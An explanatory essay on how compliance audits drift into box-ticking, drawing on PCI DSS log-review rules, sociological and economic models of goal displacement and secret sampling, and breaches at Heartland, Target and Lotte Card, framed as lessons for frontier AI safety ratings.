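# How compliance audits turn into box-ticking, and what could prevent it in frontier AI safety ratings

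## What an audit checks and what box-ticking means

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, insurers and governments use the conclusion to decide whether to trust the organisation, because they can seldom inspect it themselves. Many audits are done by a third-party auditor, a person or firm independent of the organisation, though the organisation often chooses and pays that auditor. Box-ticking is a common failure in which the organisation satisfies the criteria without achieving the safety they are meant to indicate, so the audit mainly shows that it prepares well for audits.

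### One audit cycle

The payment card industry has an unusually well-documented audit. Companies that handle card data work to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which has 12 principal requirements, ranging from network controls to staff policies. The Council revises the standard every few years. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still current when the Council requested comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The Council writes the standard, but card brands and acquirers (the banks that process card payments for merchants) decide who must prove compliance.

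A company that needs a full assessment hires an assessor, and the work starts with setting the scope, which covers the systems, people and places that handle card data or could affect the security of that data. Companies must treat any network outside the scope as untrusted, since nobody has checked it. The assessor then examines documents, settings and records, watches people and systems at work, and interviews staff.

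Large companies have too many machines and records to check one by one, so the assessor may take a sample. The Council's sampling rules are designed to prevent some obvious ways of gaming the sample. An assessor may sample servers or employees but may not skip any requirement. The company must have no influence on the selection, and each assessment needs a different sample. For a recurring task, the assessor should try to spread the sample over the whole period under review.

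Even an honestly chosen sample can miss failures. If staff skipped a daily task on 18 days of the year and the assessor checks 25 days at random, the chance of finding no skipped day is about 27 percent. If staff skipped 36 days, it is still about 7 percent.

The assessment produces a detailed report and an Attestation of Compliance, which serves as the certificate. The company submits both to whoever asked for proof. If the report lists a requirement as not in place, the company corrects the fault and the assessor checks again; a control that is only scheduled does not count. Other people then rely on the result, often without seeing much of it. The Council expects payment service providers to share the attestation with their customers, but lists the full report among the documents a company may want to keep confidential, so a customer may learn the conclusion but almost nothing about the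 evidence.

### The rule, the habit and the intruder

Requirement 10.4.1 of the standard requires companies to review important security logs, the automatic records of who did what on a system, at least once a day. The PCI Security Standards Council's reason is that many breaches happen months before anyone detects them, and its *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) adds that daily review can greatly reduce the exposure from a breach. The assessor reads the company's policies to confirm that they call for daily review, and watches the process and interviews staff to confirm that the reviews take place. Next to these two tests, the Council prints an objective, which is to identify suspicious activity quickly and so limit the damage.

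That makes three separate facts: the company has a rule, its staff follow the rule, and its staff catch intruders. Staff can ignore a rule, or follow it without catching anyone. For example, an employee might open the log each morning, scroll for two minutes and mark the day as reviewed while an intruder copies card numbers. Since 31 March 2025 companies have had to use automated tools for these reviews, but a tool can also run every day and miss an intruder if its alert thresholds are set too high.

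Evidence that a procedure exists or that people followed it is a *process indicator*. *Outcome validation* means checking whether the procedure produced the intended safety. For log review, a tester could stage a harmless mock attack and time how long staff take to report it. An investigator could also review known intrusions and count the days before anyone noticed each one. Counting caught intruders would not be enough, because a year with none may mean that nobody tried to get in or that nobody noticed those who did.

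PCI DSS takes some account of outcomes. It includes regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and offers a "customized approach" for companies with mature risk management. Under that approach, a company may design its own control, and the assessor must devise tests to show that the control meets the requirement's objective. Under the ordinary "defined approach", the company must meet the requirement as written, and the objective is only guidance. That company passes requirement 10.4.1 by reviewing its logs daily, even if the reviews would not catch an intruder.

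Auditors rely on process indicators largely because these are what they have time to check. According to Dixon-Burnett's *The theatre of compliance*, an article for the International Compliance Association, a regulator can review a hundred policies in a day. Finding out whether the policies prevented any harm takes long follow-up and a comparison with what would have happened without them. Companies rationally put their effort into what auditors check. Dixon-Burnett's main example is British anti-money-laundering regulation. International assessors called the regime "well-developed and robust" in 2018, yet an official estimate puts the money laundered through the UK at over £100 billion a year. This contrast is only limited evidence that the regime fails, since nobody knows how much money would be laundered without the rules.

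Asking for outcomes does not automatically prevent box-ticking. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority now wants financial firms to demonstrate good results for their customers. Dixon-Burnett points out that this will work only if the authority looks at the results themselves. If it settles for evidence that firms have been thinking about results, firms can meet the requirement by producing one more document.

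### Goal displacement, ritual and theater

All of this can happen without bad faith. Robert K. Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) explains how conscientious people end up serving a rule at the expense of its purpose. A large organisation needs its staff to behave reliably, so it instils a devotion to the rules that is stronger than the work strictly needs, as a safety margin. Over time, staff become attached to the rules themselves rather than to the organisation's aims. When a case arises that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, staff apply them anyway, even where that defeats their purpose. Merton, a sociologist, called this the displacement of goals. Pensions and promotion by seniority reinforce it by rewarding people for conforming.

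Merton's example of rules displacing goals is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau held that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on a ship under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base that Americans had explored and occupied. The bureau said it could not assume the base was American soil. The officials applied the rule carefully and correctly. Merton did not measure how often rules displace goals in this way.

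In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the financial kind. A ritual, in this sense, reassures people because someone performs it, more or less regardless of what it uncovers. Power also studied the pressure to "make things auditable". An outsider can check only what leaves a record, so organisations come to arrange their work around records. For example, value-for-money audits were supposed to judge outcomes and the effectiveness of policy, but in practice they tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency, according to a summary of Power's work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

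*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three criticisms of the thesis: the book focused heavily on Britain, lacked a theory of the mechanism that keeps audit culture going, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases where the effect had already appeared. The last criticism matters most for concerns about box-ticking, because examples of hollow audits, however many, cannot show what share of audits are hollow. Power's position is also milder than the word "ritual" suggests. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) models how auditing sustains itself and concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it.

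*Security theater* is a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. TechTarget's *What is security theater?* traces the term to *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives examples such as the guards who look at photo ID in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks.

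*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theater is sometimes worthwhile. Its example is the electronic ankle tags that some hospitals put on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if anyone carries a baby out of the ward. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, so the risk to any one baby was around 1 in 375,000. The tags mainly calm the parents, and Schneier thinks that reasonable because parents fear abduction more than the facts warrant. Theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are. The same test applies to an audit certificate, which also affects the confidence of people who cannot check for themselves.

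### Four failures that people confuse

When people complain that an audit failed, they may mean any of four things.

The standard may omit a danger. For example, staff may review every log the rules require while an intruder gets in through a system that is not on the list. The Council itself describes PCI DSS as a minimum set of requirements, to which companies may add. The employee who marks logs as reviewed without reading them is a borderline case. A neighbouring requirement obliges staff to deal with the anomalies they identify, but it does not cover anomalies they overlook.

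In other cases the standard is adequate but the auditor misses a violation. For example, staff might skip the reviews throughout August, and the auditor's sample might include no days from that month. The auditor might also lack the skill to recognise a problem, or have reasons not to look hard for one.

An organisation may also comply only for the assessor's visit. For example, staff may start reading the logs a few weeks before the assessor arrives and stop once the assessor has gone. The assessor sees real log reviews, but they don't represent the rest of the year. First assessments under PCI DSS are particularly vulnerable to this. A company assessed on a periodic requirement for the first time only needs to have done the task in the most recent period and to have written procedures for continuing it. For a quarterly task, that means doing it once, whereas later assessments require it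 four times. This is sensible because a newcomer may have no history to show, but it makes a first certificate weaker evidence that the company does the task regularly.

Finally, someone may falsify records, for instance by filling in six months of missing log reviews the night before the audit. If the forgery is good enough, even a competent auditor applying a sound standard will reach the wrong conclusion.

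Only some of these failures are box-ticking in the strict sense. A company that follows an incomplete standard, or behaves well only while the auditor is there, does meet the criteria when it is checked. A company that forges its records, or passes because the auditor was careless, does not. These problems also need different remedies. A surprise visit can catch staff who read the logs only when they expect an auditor, but it won't fix a standard that omits a danger, and adding requirements to the standard won't stop a company from forging its records.

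### Why auditors use checklists anyway

Checklists require less documentation and less effort to validate than the alternative in PCI DSS, the customized approach, which the Council intends only for companies that already manage risk well. Fixed requirements also show companies that are new to security where to begin. Assessors on the ordinary route all apply the same tests, so a bank can compare two merchants examined by different assessors.

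They also limit arbitrary judgement. Merton, though interested in what goes wrong with rules, noted that rules recognised by both sides protect a subordinate from a superior's whims. Similarly, a company under audit can point to the text and argue if an assessor marks it down. An assessor free to judge whether a company is really secure could look past the paperwork, but could also be lenient to a friend, harsh to a rival or mistaken, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

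Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A safety rating is a published grade or score that compares these developers' safety practices. As in the log example, a developer can publish a policy on dangerous capabilities and follow it exactly, but its safeguards still may not work.

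## Theory: why audits drift and when unpredictability helps

Merton traced goal displacement to the devotion to rules that organisations instil in their staff. Economists can derive much the same drift from models in which people respond only to rewards. They can also use these models to identify when an auditor should keep part of an audit secret, and when secrecy produces less safety than a published checklist.

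### Rewards for what an auditor can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills that standardized exams cover, and preferred a fixed salary. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her performance rating.

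The model has a principal, who sets the rewards, and an agent, who does the work. In an audit, the agent is the company, and the principal is whoever rewards it for a good result, such as a customer or a regulator. In the simplest version, the agent has two tasks. The principal can measure effort on task 1, with some random error, but cannot measure effort on task 2. The agent therefore receives a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured effort on task 1.

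Write C₁ for the cost to the agent of one more unit of task 1, and C₂ for the cost of one more unit of task 2. The agent adds effort to each task until the last unit costs exactly what it earns:

α = C₁ and 0 = C₂

An agent who earns nothing extra for task 2 may still do some of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and stop when more would become a burden. Trouble arises when the tasks compete for the same time or money, so that doing more of task 1 makes task 2 more costly. The best reward for task 1 is then

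α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the same effect within each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each unit it adds to task 1. The numerator is therefore the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward if the agent dislikes risk (r), if the measurement is noisy (σ²) or if effort responds weakly to rewards (the last bracket).

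For example, suppose a security team spends 8 hours a week on log reviews, which an auditor can count, and 8 hours hunting for intruders, which the auditor cannot. Each extra hour of reviews takes half an hour from hunting, so a reward that raises reviews to 12 hours cuts hunting to 6. If an hour of reviews prevents £100 of losses and an hour of hunting prevents £300, the extra reviews prevent £400 of losses but the reduced hunting allows £600. The top line of the formula is 100 − 150 = −50, so the reward does harm however accurately the auditor counts the reviews. If an hour of hunting prevented only £150 of losses, the reward would be worth having.

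Doing one task can make another easier. A team that keeps an accurate list of its machines will find it easier to hunt for intruders on them. C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding the team for the list also encourages it to hunt for intruders. A checklist does the least damage when its items make the unlisted work easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose finishing date is easy to measure but whose care is impossible to measure. If the job is worthless without care, and working faster leaves less time for care, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would move all the contractor's effort to speed. By the same reasoning, nobody should attach large rewards to an audit score that omits something essential. This conclusion depends heavily on the company being willing to work on safety without outside pressure. If it would spend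 nothing on safety otherwise, there is no safety effort for low rewards to protect.

Their other remedy is to divide the work, giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are hard to measure. A company could have compliance staff produce the audit evidence while a separate team, with no targets based on the audit, looks for intruders. The two teams would still compete for the company's money. Some work also cannot be split this way, because the person who does a task usually determines both its speed and its quality.

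### Higher stakes

People outside the audit can raise α without changing the criteria. An insurer might base premiums on the audit score, or a regulator might supervise high scorers less. In the security team's case, doubling the reward would raise log reviews to 16 hours and cut hunting to 4. Higher stakes also make it more rewarding to manipulate the score, as the teacher in Greenville did. Even a score that was a fair guide to safety can therefore become unreliable once people start to use it.

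Organisations can game a ranking when they know how it is scored. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools did this with the *U.S. News* ranking, which published its scoring formula. Without training better lawyers, schools raised their students' median test score by cutting full-time intake, and raised their employment figure by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. The paper also cites research on American hospital report cards, which encouraged hospitals to avoid sick patients.

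### The auditor's side

Auditors respond to rewards too. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who fails the company may lose a client. In an invented example, an auditor expects £100,000 of future profit from a client, and failing it would raise the chance of losing that business by 40 percentage points. Failing the client would then cost the auditor £40,000 on average. If overlooking a fault carried a 1 percent chance of a £2 million claim, passing the client would cost £20,000 on average, so the auditor would do better financially by passing it. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this incentive on real auditors by changing who chose and paid them.

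Even an honest auditor has reason to like checklists, because a ticked box is easier to defend than a judgement. After a breach, an auditor who followed the list can point to it, while one who skipped a routine test to pursue something more worrying must justify that choice to people who already know how things turned out. A 1993 model by Dye, summarised in Gao and Zhang's *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (2017), considers the extreme case, in which an auditor who meets the standard is completely safe from liability. If the standard becomes too demanding, the auditor may find it cheaper to fall short and accept the liability, so a stricter standard can produce a worse audit.

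In Gao and Zhang's model, a company pays an auditor a negotiated fee to check a project before investing in it. More audit work lowers the chance that the auditor approves a bad project. When auditors do approve one, the legal system makes some of them compensate the investors and lets others escape. Each auditor learns which group it is in before deciding how much work to do. Those who expect to escape do as little as they can, and a minimum standard forces them to do more.

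The same minimum also binds conscientious auditors. They must carry out tests they would rightly have skipped for a particular client, and because they have less room to use their expertise, they have less reason to acquire it. In the short run, while expertise is fixed, a stricter standard always improves audit quality, though it may cost more than it is worth. In the long run, it can raise fees and lower quality. The 2019 version of Gao and Zhang's article adds that stricter standards can benefit auditors at the expense of the companies they audit.

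In 2004 America's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, issued rules that required an unprecedented amount of detailed testing of companies' financial controls. In 2007 it conceded that specific requirements "could contribute to a checklist approach to compliance", removed many of them and left more to auditors' judgement.

In Gao and Zhang's model, tight standards are better where auditors' incentives are poor, and looser ones are better where the work is complex. A new field with complicated systems and client-paid auditors has both features, so the two recommendations conflict. The model also assumes that the client wants an accurate report because it is about to invest. This leaves out an important motive, since a company that needs a certificate mostly wants to pass.

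### Published and secret samples

A published list suits both sides, since the company knows what to prepare and the auditor knows what to defend. An obvious countermeasure is to keep the list secret, and Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when to do so by comparing exams with speed traps. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they don't know, then on every road they must weigh the gain from speeding against the chance of a fine. That may slow them down everywhere, or nowhere if patrols are rare and fines are low. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where compliance is hard, so students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires.

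Suppose a company has 100 safety tasks that cost 1 each. The auditor checks 20 of them and fines the company F for each of those it has not done. If the company knows which 20 will be checked, it skips the other 80 and does those 20 only if F exceeds 1. If the auditor picks the 20 at random, each task has a one in five chance of being checked, so skipping it costs an average of 0.2F in fines. The company then does all 100 tasks if F exceeds 5, and none otherwise.

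| Fine per missing task | Tasks done, sample published | Tasks done, sample secret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 5 | 20 | 100 |

Secrecy raises the number of tasks done from 20 to 100 if the fine is 6, but lowers it from 20 to 0 if the fine is 3. When the sample is published, no fine can get the company to do more than 20 tasks. If the auditor keeps the sample secret, it can make up for a low fine by checking more tasks, since checking 40 instead of 20 lowers the critical fine from 5 to 2.5.

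An auditor limited to a fine of 3 and 20 checks can do better by keeping only part of the plan secret. If the auditor names 50 tasks and randomly checks 20 of them, the chance that each is checked rises to 40 percent, and the average penalty for skipping one rises to 1.2. The company then does all 50, compared with 20 when the sample is published and none when it is fully secret. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related result for policing. Random bursts of intense enforcement can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime, even though enforcement is thinner the rest of the time.

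All these counts give every task equal weight. If 20 of them prevent most accidents and the auditor knows which, publishing those 20 could be better than getting the company to do 50 chosen without regard to importance.

### Hiding the weights of a score

Ratings usually combine several indicators into one score, so an assessor can publish the indicators but hide how much each one counts. Ederer and colleagues model a company with two tasks, one of which is easier for it. Only the company knows which. The assessor can measure both, with some error, and wants the company to balance its effort between them.

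If the assessor publishes equal weights for the two tasks, the company puts all its effort into the one it finds easier. Extra weight on the harder task would correct this, but the assessor doesn't know which task that is. Letting each company choose between two formulas doesn't help either, because a company prefers the one that gives extra weight to the task it finds easier.

Ederer and colleagues propose publishing two formulas, each favouring a different task, and leaving the choice between them to chance. The company learns the result only after it has done the work. In the simplest version, one task counts in full and the other not at all. A company that has worked on only one task then faces a gamble, and if it dislikes risk, it insures itself by working on both. As long as it does some of each, the gap between its efforts on the two tasks is

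gap = ln(λ) / (rβ)

Here λ is the cost of the more expensive task divided by the cost of the cheaper one, r is the company's risk aversion, and β is the reward per unit of the task that counts. The gap shrinks as the company becomes more risk-averse or the reward grows. A risk-neutral company works only on its cheaper task, as it would under published equal weights.

Lazear's secret sample can work even on a company that doesn't mind risk, because the threat of fines extends to tasks the auditor has no time to check. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the assessor measures everything, and hiding the weights works only because the company fears they will turn out to be unfavorable. A large company with many sources of income may not mind one poor score, though executives whose bonuses depend on that score may.

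Hidden weights also create risk for whoever is being judged. In an employment contract, the employer has to pay more to compensate for that risk. In a voluntary rating, companies might refuse to take part. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if any one of three conditions is missing: the company's private knowledge of its costs, enough dislike of risk, or a strong enough need for balance. Hidden weights do best if the cost difference is small, if the company is very cautious and the indicators are accurate, or if the errors in the two indicators tend to move together.

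An assessor might instead pick the formula after seeing the results. In the model this works at least as well, because the assessor pays the reward and so picks the formula that pays a lopsided company less. A rating organisation pays no reward, so it lacks that incentive and might use the freedom to favour a company it likes.

### Costs, fines and separate tasks

The audit example assumes that the auditor knows what the tasks cost. With a secret sample and a fine of 6, the average penalty for skipping a task is 1.2. If each task actually costs 1.5, the company does none of them, whereas it would still do 20 if the sample were published. An auditor who is unsure of the costs therefore takes a larger risk by keeping the sample secret, unless the fine is far above the critical level.

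Costs also vary between tasks. If half of the 100 tasks cost 0.5 each and half cost 2, a secret sample with a fine of 6 gets the company to do the 50 cheap ones. That is more than 20, but the company skips every expensive task, and those may include some of the most valuable safety work.

Companies may not pay the fines in full. If appeals and settlements halve them, a fine of 6 works like a fine of 3, and a company facing a secret sample does none of the tasks instead of all 100. Many audits have no fines. If the only consequence is the correction that PCI DSS requires, the penalty for skipping a one-off task is roughly the cost of doing it late. A one in five chance of that gives the company little reason to do the task on time. Losing a certificate may hurt more, because customers leave. If the certificate depends on having no missing tasks in the sample, the company does the 20 published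 tasks when the certificate is worth more than 20 to it, but does all 100 for a secret sample only when the certificate is worth more than 100. As with fines, publishing the sample works over a wide range where secrecy fails.

The example also assumes that the effort and benefit of each task don't depend on the other tasks. In practice, one logging system might serve 30 tasks, so a company that builds it for the published ones can do many of the others with little extra work. That makes a published sample less harmful than it looks in the table. The benefits may also depend on each other. If an intruder needs only one weakness, fixing 20 out of 100 achieves little, which strengthens the case for a secret sample backed by a heavy fine.

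Inspection schedules can also become known to the people being inspected. In *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation (2018)*, a field experiment on illegal fish sales, vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspections were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule, because they had learned more about the timetable from the extra visits. But companies need to know that a check is likely, or they have no reason to prepare for one. *Visible or Covert? (2026)*, a study of ticket inspections on public transport, describes how uniformed inspectors make passengers think they are more likely to be caught, while inspectors in plain clothes may catch more offenders but deter fewer. An auditor can get some deterrence and some detection by announcing how many checks to expect without revealing when or where they will happen.

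No sampling method covers work that nobody can check. Suppose a company has a fixed safety budget of 110. With a published sample and a fine of 6, it spends 20 on the listed tasks and has 90 left for everything else. With a secret sample, it spends 100 on the list and has 10 left. Secrecy greatly improves safety if the list covers most of what matters, but if the most valuable work is outside the list, it greatly worsens the diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

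### Is it fair to hide the test?

Companies can reasonably object that they should know in advance what an auditor will judge them on. If the criteria were hidden, an assessor could punish a company for failing to guess what the assessor wanted, and the company would lose the protection that Merton saw in rules both sides recognise. Favouritism would also be hard to detect. Some online retailers, for example, have asked Google to be more open about how it ranks search results, but Google has become more secretive to prevent manipulation. There is a similar dispute over bank stress tests.

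An auditor can make the goal public and still keep the sample secret. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood also drew a comparison with exams in 2004, when they recommended less predictable assessment of English hospitals. Students know the syllabus but not the questions, and few people think that unfair. Similarly, a company can know all 100 tasks and the odds that each will be checked. The auditor can publish its sampling method beforehand and the sample afterwards, so the company can contest a finding.

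This reply doesn't justify vague criteria. A company that doesn't know what will be sampled still knows what it has to do, but a vague requirement may leave it unsure. Some legal scholars defend vague standards because people can satisfy the wording of precise ones while defeating their purpose. But in a 2013 model by Ye and Simunic, as summarised by Gao and Zhang, vague auditing standards can help only when regulators cannot set the standards' strictness correctly.

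Secret samples also make comparisons between companies depend partly on luck. If two companies have each skipped 20 of the 100 tasks, a random check of 20 tasks will find four skipped on average, but it might find two at one company and six at the other. A published rating would then rank the first company higher, although both skipped the same number of tasks. Larger samples reduce the problem, and publishing a margin of error beside each score would help readers avoid taking small differences seriously.

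## Certified organisations that later failed

Economists' models explain how an audit could drift away from safety, and investigations of real failures add detail that the models lack. Some of the most detailed investigations come from the payment card industry, where criminals stole from several companies soon after an assessor had certified them.

### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland processed card payments for more than 250,000 American merchants. Cheney (2010) reconstructed its breach in *Heartland Payment Systems*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia after a workshop with the company's chief executive, Robert Carr. In late 2007, attackers entered Heartland's corporate network through a web form whose code was about eight years old. They used SQL injection, which involves typing database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. They then spent almost six months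 hiding from antivirus software while they looked for a way into the separate network that handled payments. Once inside, they installed a program that copied card details passing through the network.

The security firm Trustwave certified Heartland under PCI DSS in April 2008, months after intruders had entered its corporate network. Heartland disclosed the breach on 20 January 2009. *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) puts the loss at 130 million cards, above the previous record of 94 million, but a court document quoted in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* gives 130 million as the combined total for Heartland and another company, Hannaford. By May 2010 the breach had cost Heartland $139.4 million, including a settlement of nearly $60 million with Visa.

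Visa publishes a list of service providers that have proved their compliance. In February 2009 the list marked Heartland as under review, and by 12 March it no longer included the company (DataBreaches.net, *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay*, 2009). Heartland passed a new assessment and returned to the list on 4 May, according to a company announcement that the blogger Dissent reproduced in *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List* (2009).

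Carr blamed the assessors, telling the Star Tribune (*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*, 2014) that Trustwave's report was full of "glaring errors" and had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also said that even a correct assessment would not have stopped the breach. That claim is more believable because it weakens his complaint. Specialist investigators who knew about the break-in still needed six weeks to find its cause, so an assessor without that knowledge could easily have missed the flaw. According to Cheney, Carr's explanation was that the hundred or so approved assessment firms did not share what they knew about new attacks. Criminals had used the same method many times in the months before they attacked Heartland.

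### Target

Trustwave certified the retailer Target on 20 September 2013, according to written answers from Target's chief financial officer to a Senate committee (Mulligan, 2014). Intruders entered the network about eight weeks later, on 15 November, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014). They used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had access to Target's network for billing and project management. Between 27 November and 18 December they took details of about 40 million payment cards. They also took personal data on up to 70 million customers.

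Target owned software that detected the attack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press and expert accounts, reports that the software sent urgent alerts each time the attackers installed a program to extract the data. Target's security team did not respond, and had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December. An auditor could truthfully have recorded that Target had intrusion detection, and only a staged attack would have revealed that nobody would respond to the alerts.

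Days after the theft became public, Target hired testers from Verizon, whose confidential report KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained. From the core network the testers could communicate directly with cash registers, and in one case they reached the checkout lanes through a deli meat scale in a different store. Staff did not follow Target's password policy, and the testers cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords within a week. Target also scanned comprehensively for security flaws but fixed them late or not at all. Its outer defences were fairly strong by February 2014, when the testers failed to get into any system from the internet. A test of those defences alone would have missed most of the weaknesses inside the network.

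Trustwave may still have applied the standard correctly. PCI DSS did not require Target to keep payment systems on a separate network, and many of the weak passwords may have belonged to systems outside the assessment. But a company can leave a system out of scope only if something separates it from the card data. If Trustwave left out the corporate network, it relied on a separation that Verizon could not find three months later.

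### The assessor behind both certificates

The Star Tribune found that Trustwave had passed at least five other companies that criminals later breached. One was RBS WorldPay, a card processor that Trustwave cleared in the summer of 2008. A few months later, a gang used data from the company to make more than 15,000 fraudulent cash machine transactions in 12 hours, taking over $9.4 million. Another was Hosting.com, a cloud provider that passed in June 2012. That October, it lost control of a server holding medical groups' data.

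A former Trustwave assessor said he did about one assessment a week, and that someone on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by completing as many reports as possible. Others in the industry said Trustwave sold audits cheaply in the hope of selling the same clients more profitable security services. Most assessors' contracts also limit their liability. Each of these arrangements makes passing the client more attractive to the auditor in the earlier example, who weighs a lost client against a possible lawsuit.

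The former assessor, who had left over the quality of the work, spoke anonymously, and Trustwave declined to comment. Trustwave was also the largest firm in the business and had done thousands of audits, most of them followed by no known problem. If one audited company in 500 were breached within a year, an assessor with 3,000 clients would expect six breaches a year, even if its work were as careful as anyone else's. The Star Tribune could not calculate the actual breach rate among Trustwave's clients because Visa and MasterCard keep the list of merchants and their assessors secret.

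### Was any breached company compliant?

In March 2009, Visa announced that no breached organisation had yet been found to be compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach (Visa, 2009). Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, applied this to Heartland in a speech, saying that the company had validated its compliance but that a lack of "ongoing vigilance" in maintaining it had left the company open to attack (quoted in Dissent, 2009, *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*).

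Compliance can lapse between yearly visits, for instance when a company connects a new server without securing it. A security engineer writing in Dark Reading (2009) asked what would happen to many compliant companies if their scans came at random times instead of on a schedule. But if lapses are common, the certificate is less useful to the people who rely on it. A merchant choosing a processor from Visa's list wants to know whether its customers' card numbers will be safe next month, and a certificate gives little assurance of that if the processor may have stopped complying a week after the visit.

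The explanation also fits Heartland poorly. The company had passed several assessments while the flawed web form was in use, and the attackers were in its corporate network before the last one. Heartland maintained that nothing significant had changed between its certification in April 2008 and the intrusion into its payment system in May, in a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant (update 1)* (Dissent, 2009). Dissent pointed out that Visa had not publicly explained how the company had broken the standard.

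If the web form violated PCI DSS, Heartland was already non-compliant when Trustwave passed it. If the form did not violate PCI DSS, the attackers got in through something the standard or the scope of the assessment left out. Either way, the break-in was not caused by the company relaxing after the assessment. Heartland may have let some other control lapse, which would make Visa's statement true without explaining the break-in. Visa did see faults of some kind. *PCI*, a critical essay on Attrition.org, quotes its head of data security as saying after the new assessment that Heartland had dealt with "previous deficiencies".

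A larger difficulty is that investigators can find a violation at almost any company. If a company has a 99 percent chance of passing each of a standard's 250 tests on a given day, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is only about 8 percent. A thorough investigator would find at least one violation at about 92 percent of such companies, including those that nobody had attacked. Investigators called in after a breach also know where to look. Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant, despite its September certificate, because breached companies almost always are.

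No breach can therefore refute Visa's claim, as long as Visa withdraws its confidence afterwards and doesn't have to give reasons. Because of the finding, Heartland also faced fines and probation, while Visa could go on describing the standard as the best defence against theft.

To make the claim testable, Visa would have to name the requirement the company broke, show that the violation predated the attack and explain how it helped the attackers. Investigators would also need to examine, just as thoroughly, some certified companies that had not been breached. If they found violations at 95 percent of the breached companies and 40 percent of the others, that would be good evidence that following the standard protects companies. If the figures were 95 and 92 percent, the violations would explain very little about why some companies were breached and others were not.

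After the Target breach, a spokesman for the PCI Security Standards Council told the Star Tribune that "compliance does not equal security." This claim is more modest and more plausible than Visa's, but it implies that a company can be correctly certified and still be unsafe.

### Lotte Card

In 2025 a South Korean company was breached even sooner after certification. On 12 August the card issuer Lotte Card received ISMS-P, the country's leading certificate for security and privacy management, after an assessment against 101 criteria (*Lotte Card Obtains Korea's Top Security Management Certification, ISMS-P*, The Asia Business Daily). Two days later an intruder began taking data from an online payment server, and by 27 August had removed 200 gigabytes, according to the regulator's account in Kyunghyang Shinmun. The data covered 2.97 million people, about 30 percent of Lotte Card's customers,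 and for 280,000 of them it included card passwords and security codes. Lotte Card had at first reported a loss of 1.7 gigabytes.

Lotte Card left a flaw in its server software unfixed for eight years after the flaw was discovered in 2017. During the last six of those years, Korea's financial supervisor inspected the company 11 times. The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Conducted 11 Inspections of Lotte Card Over 6 Years* (2025) reports that ten of these were ad hoc inspections, which focused on matters such as business practices, governance and the recruitment of cardholders. The other, a month-long regular inspection in 2022, led to sanctions for faults such as improperly appointing audit committee members.

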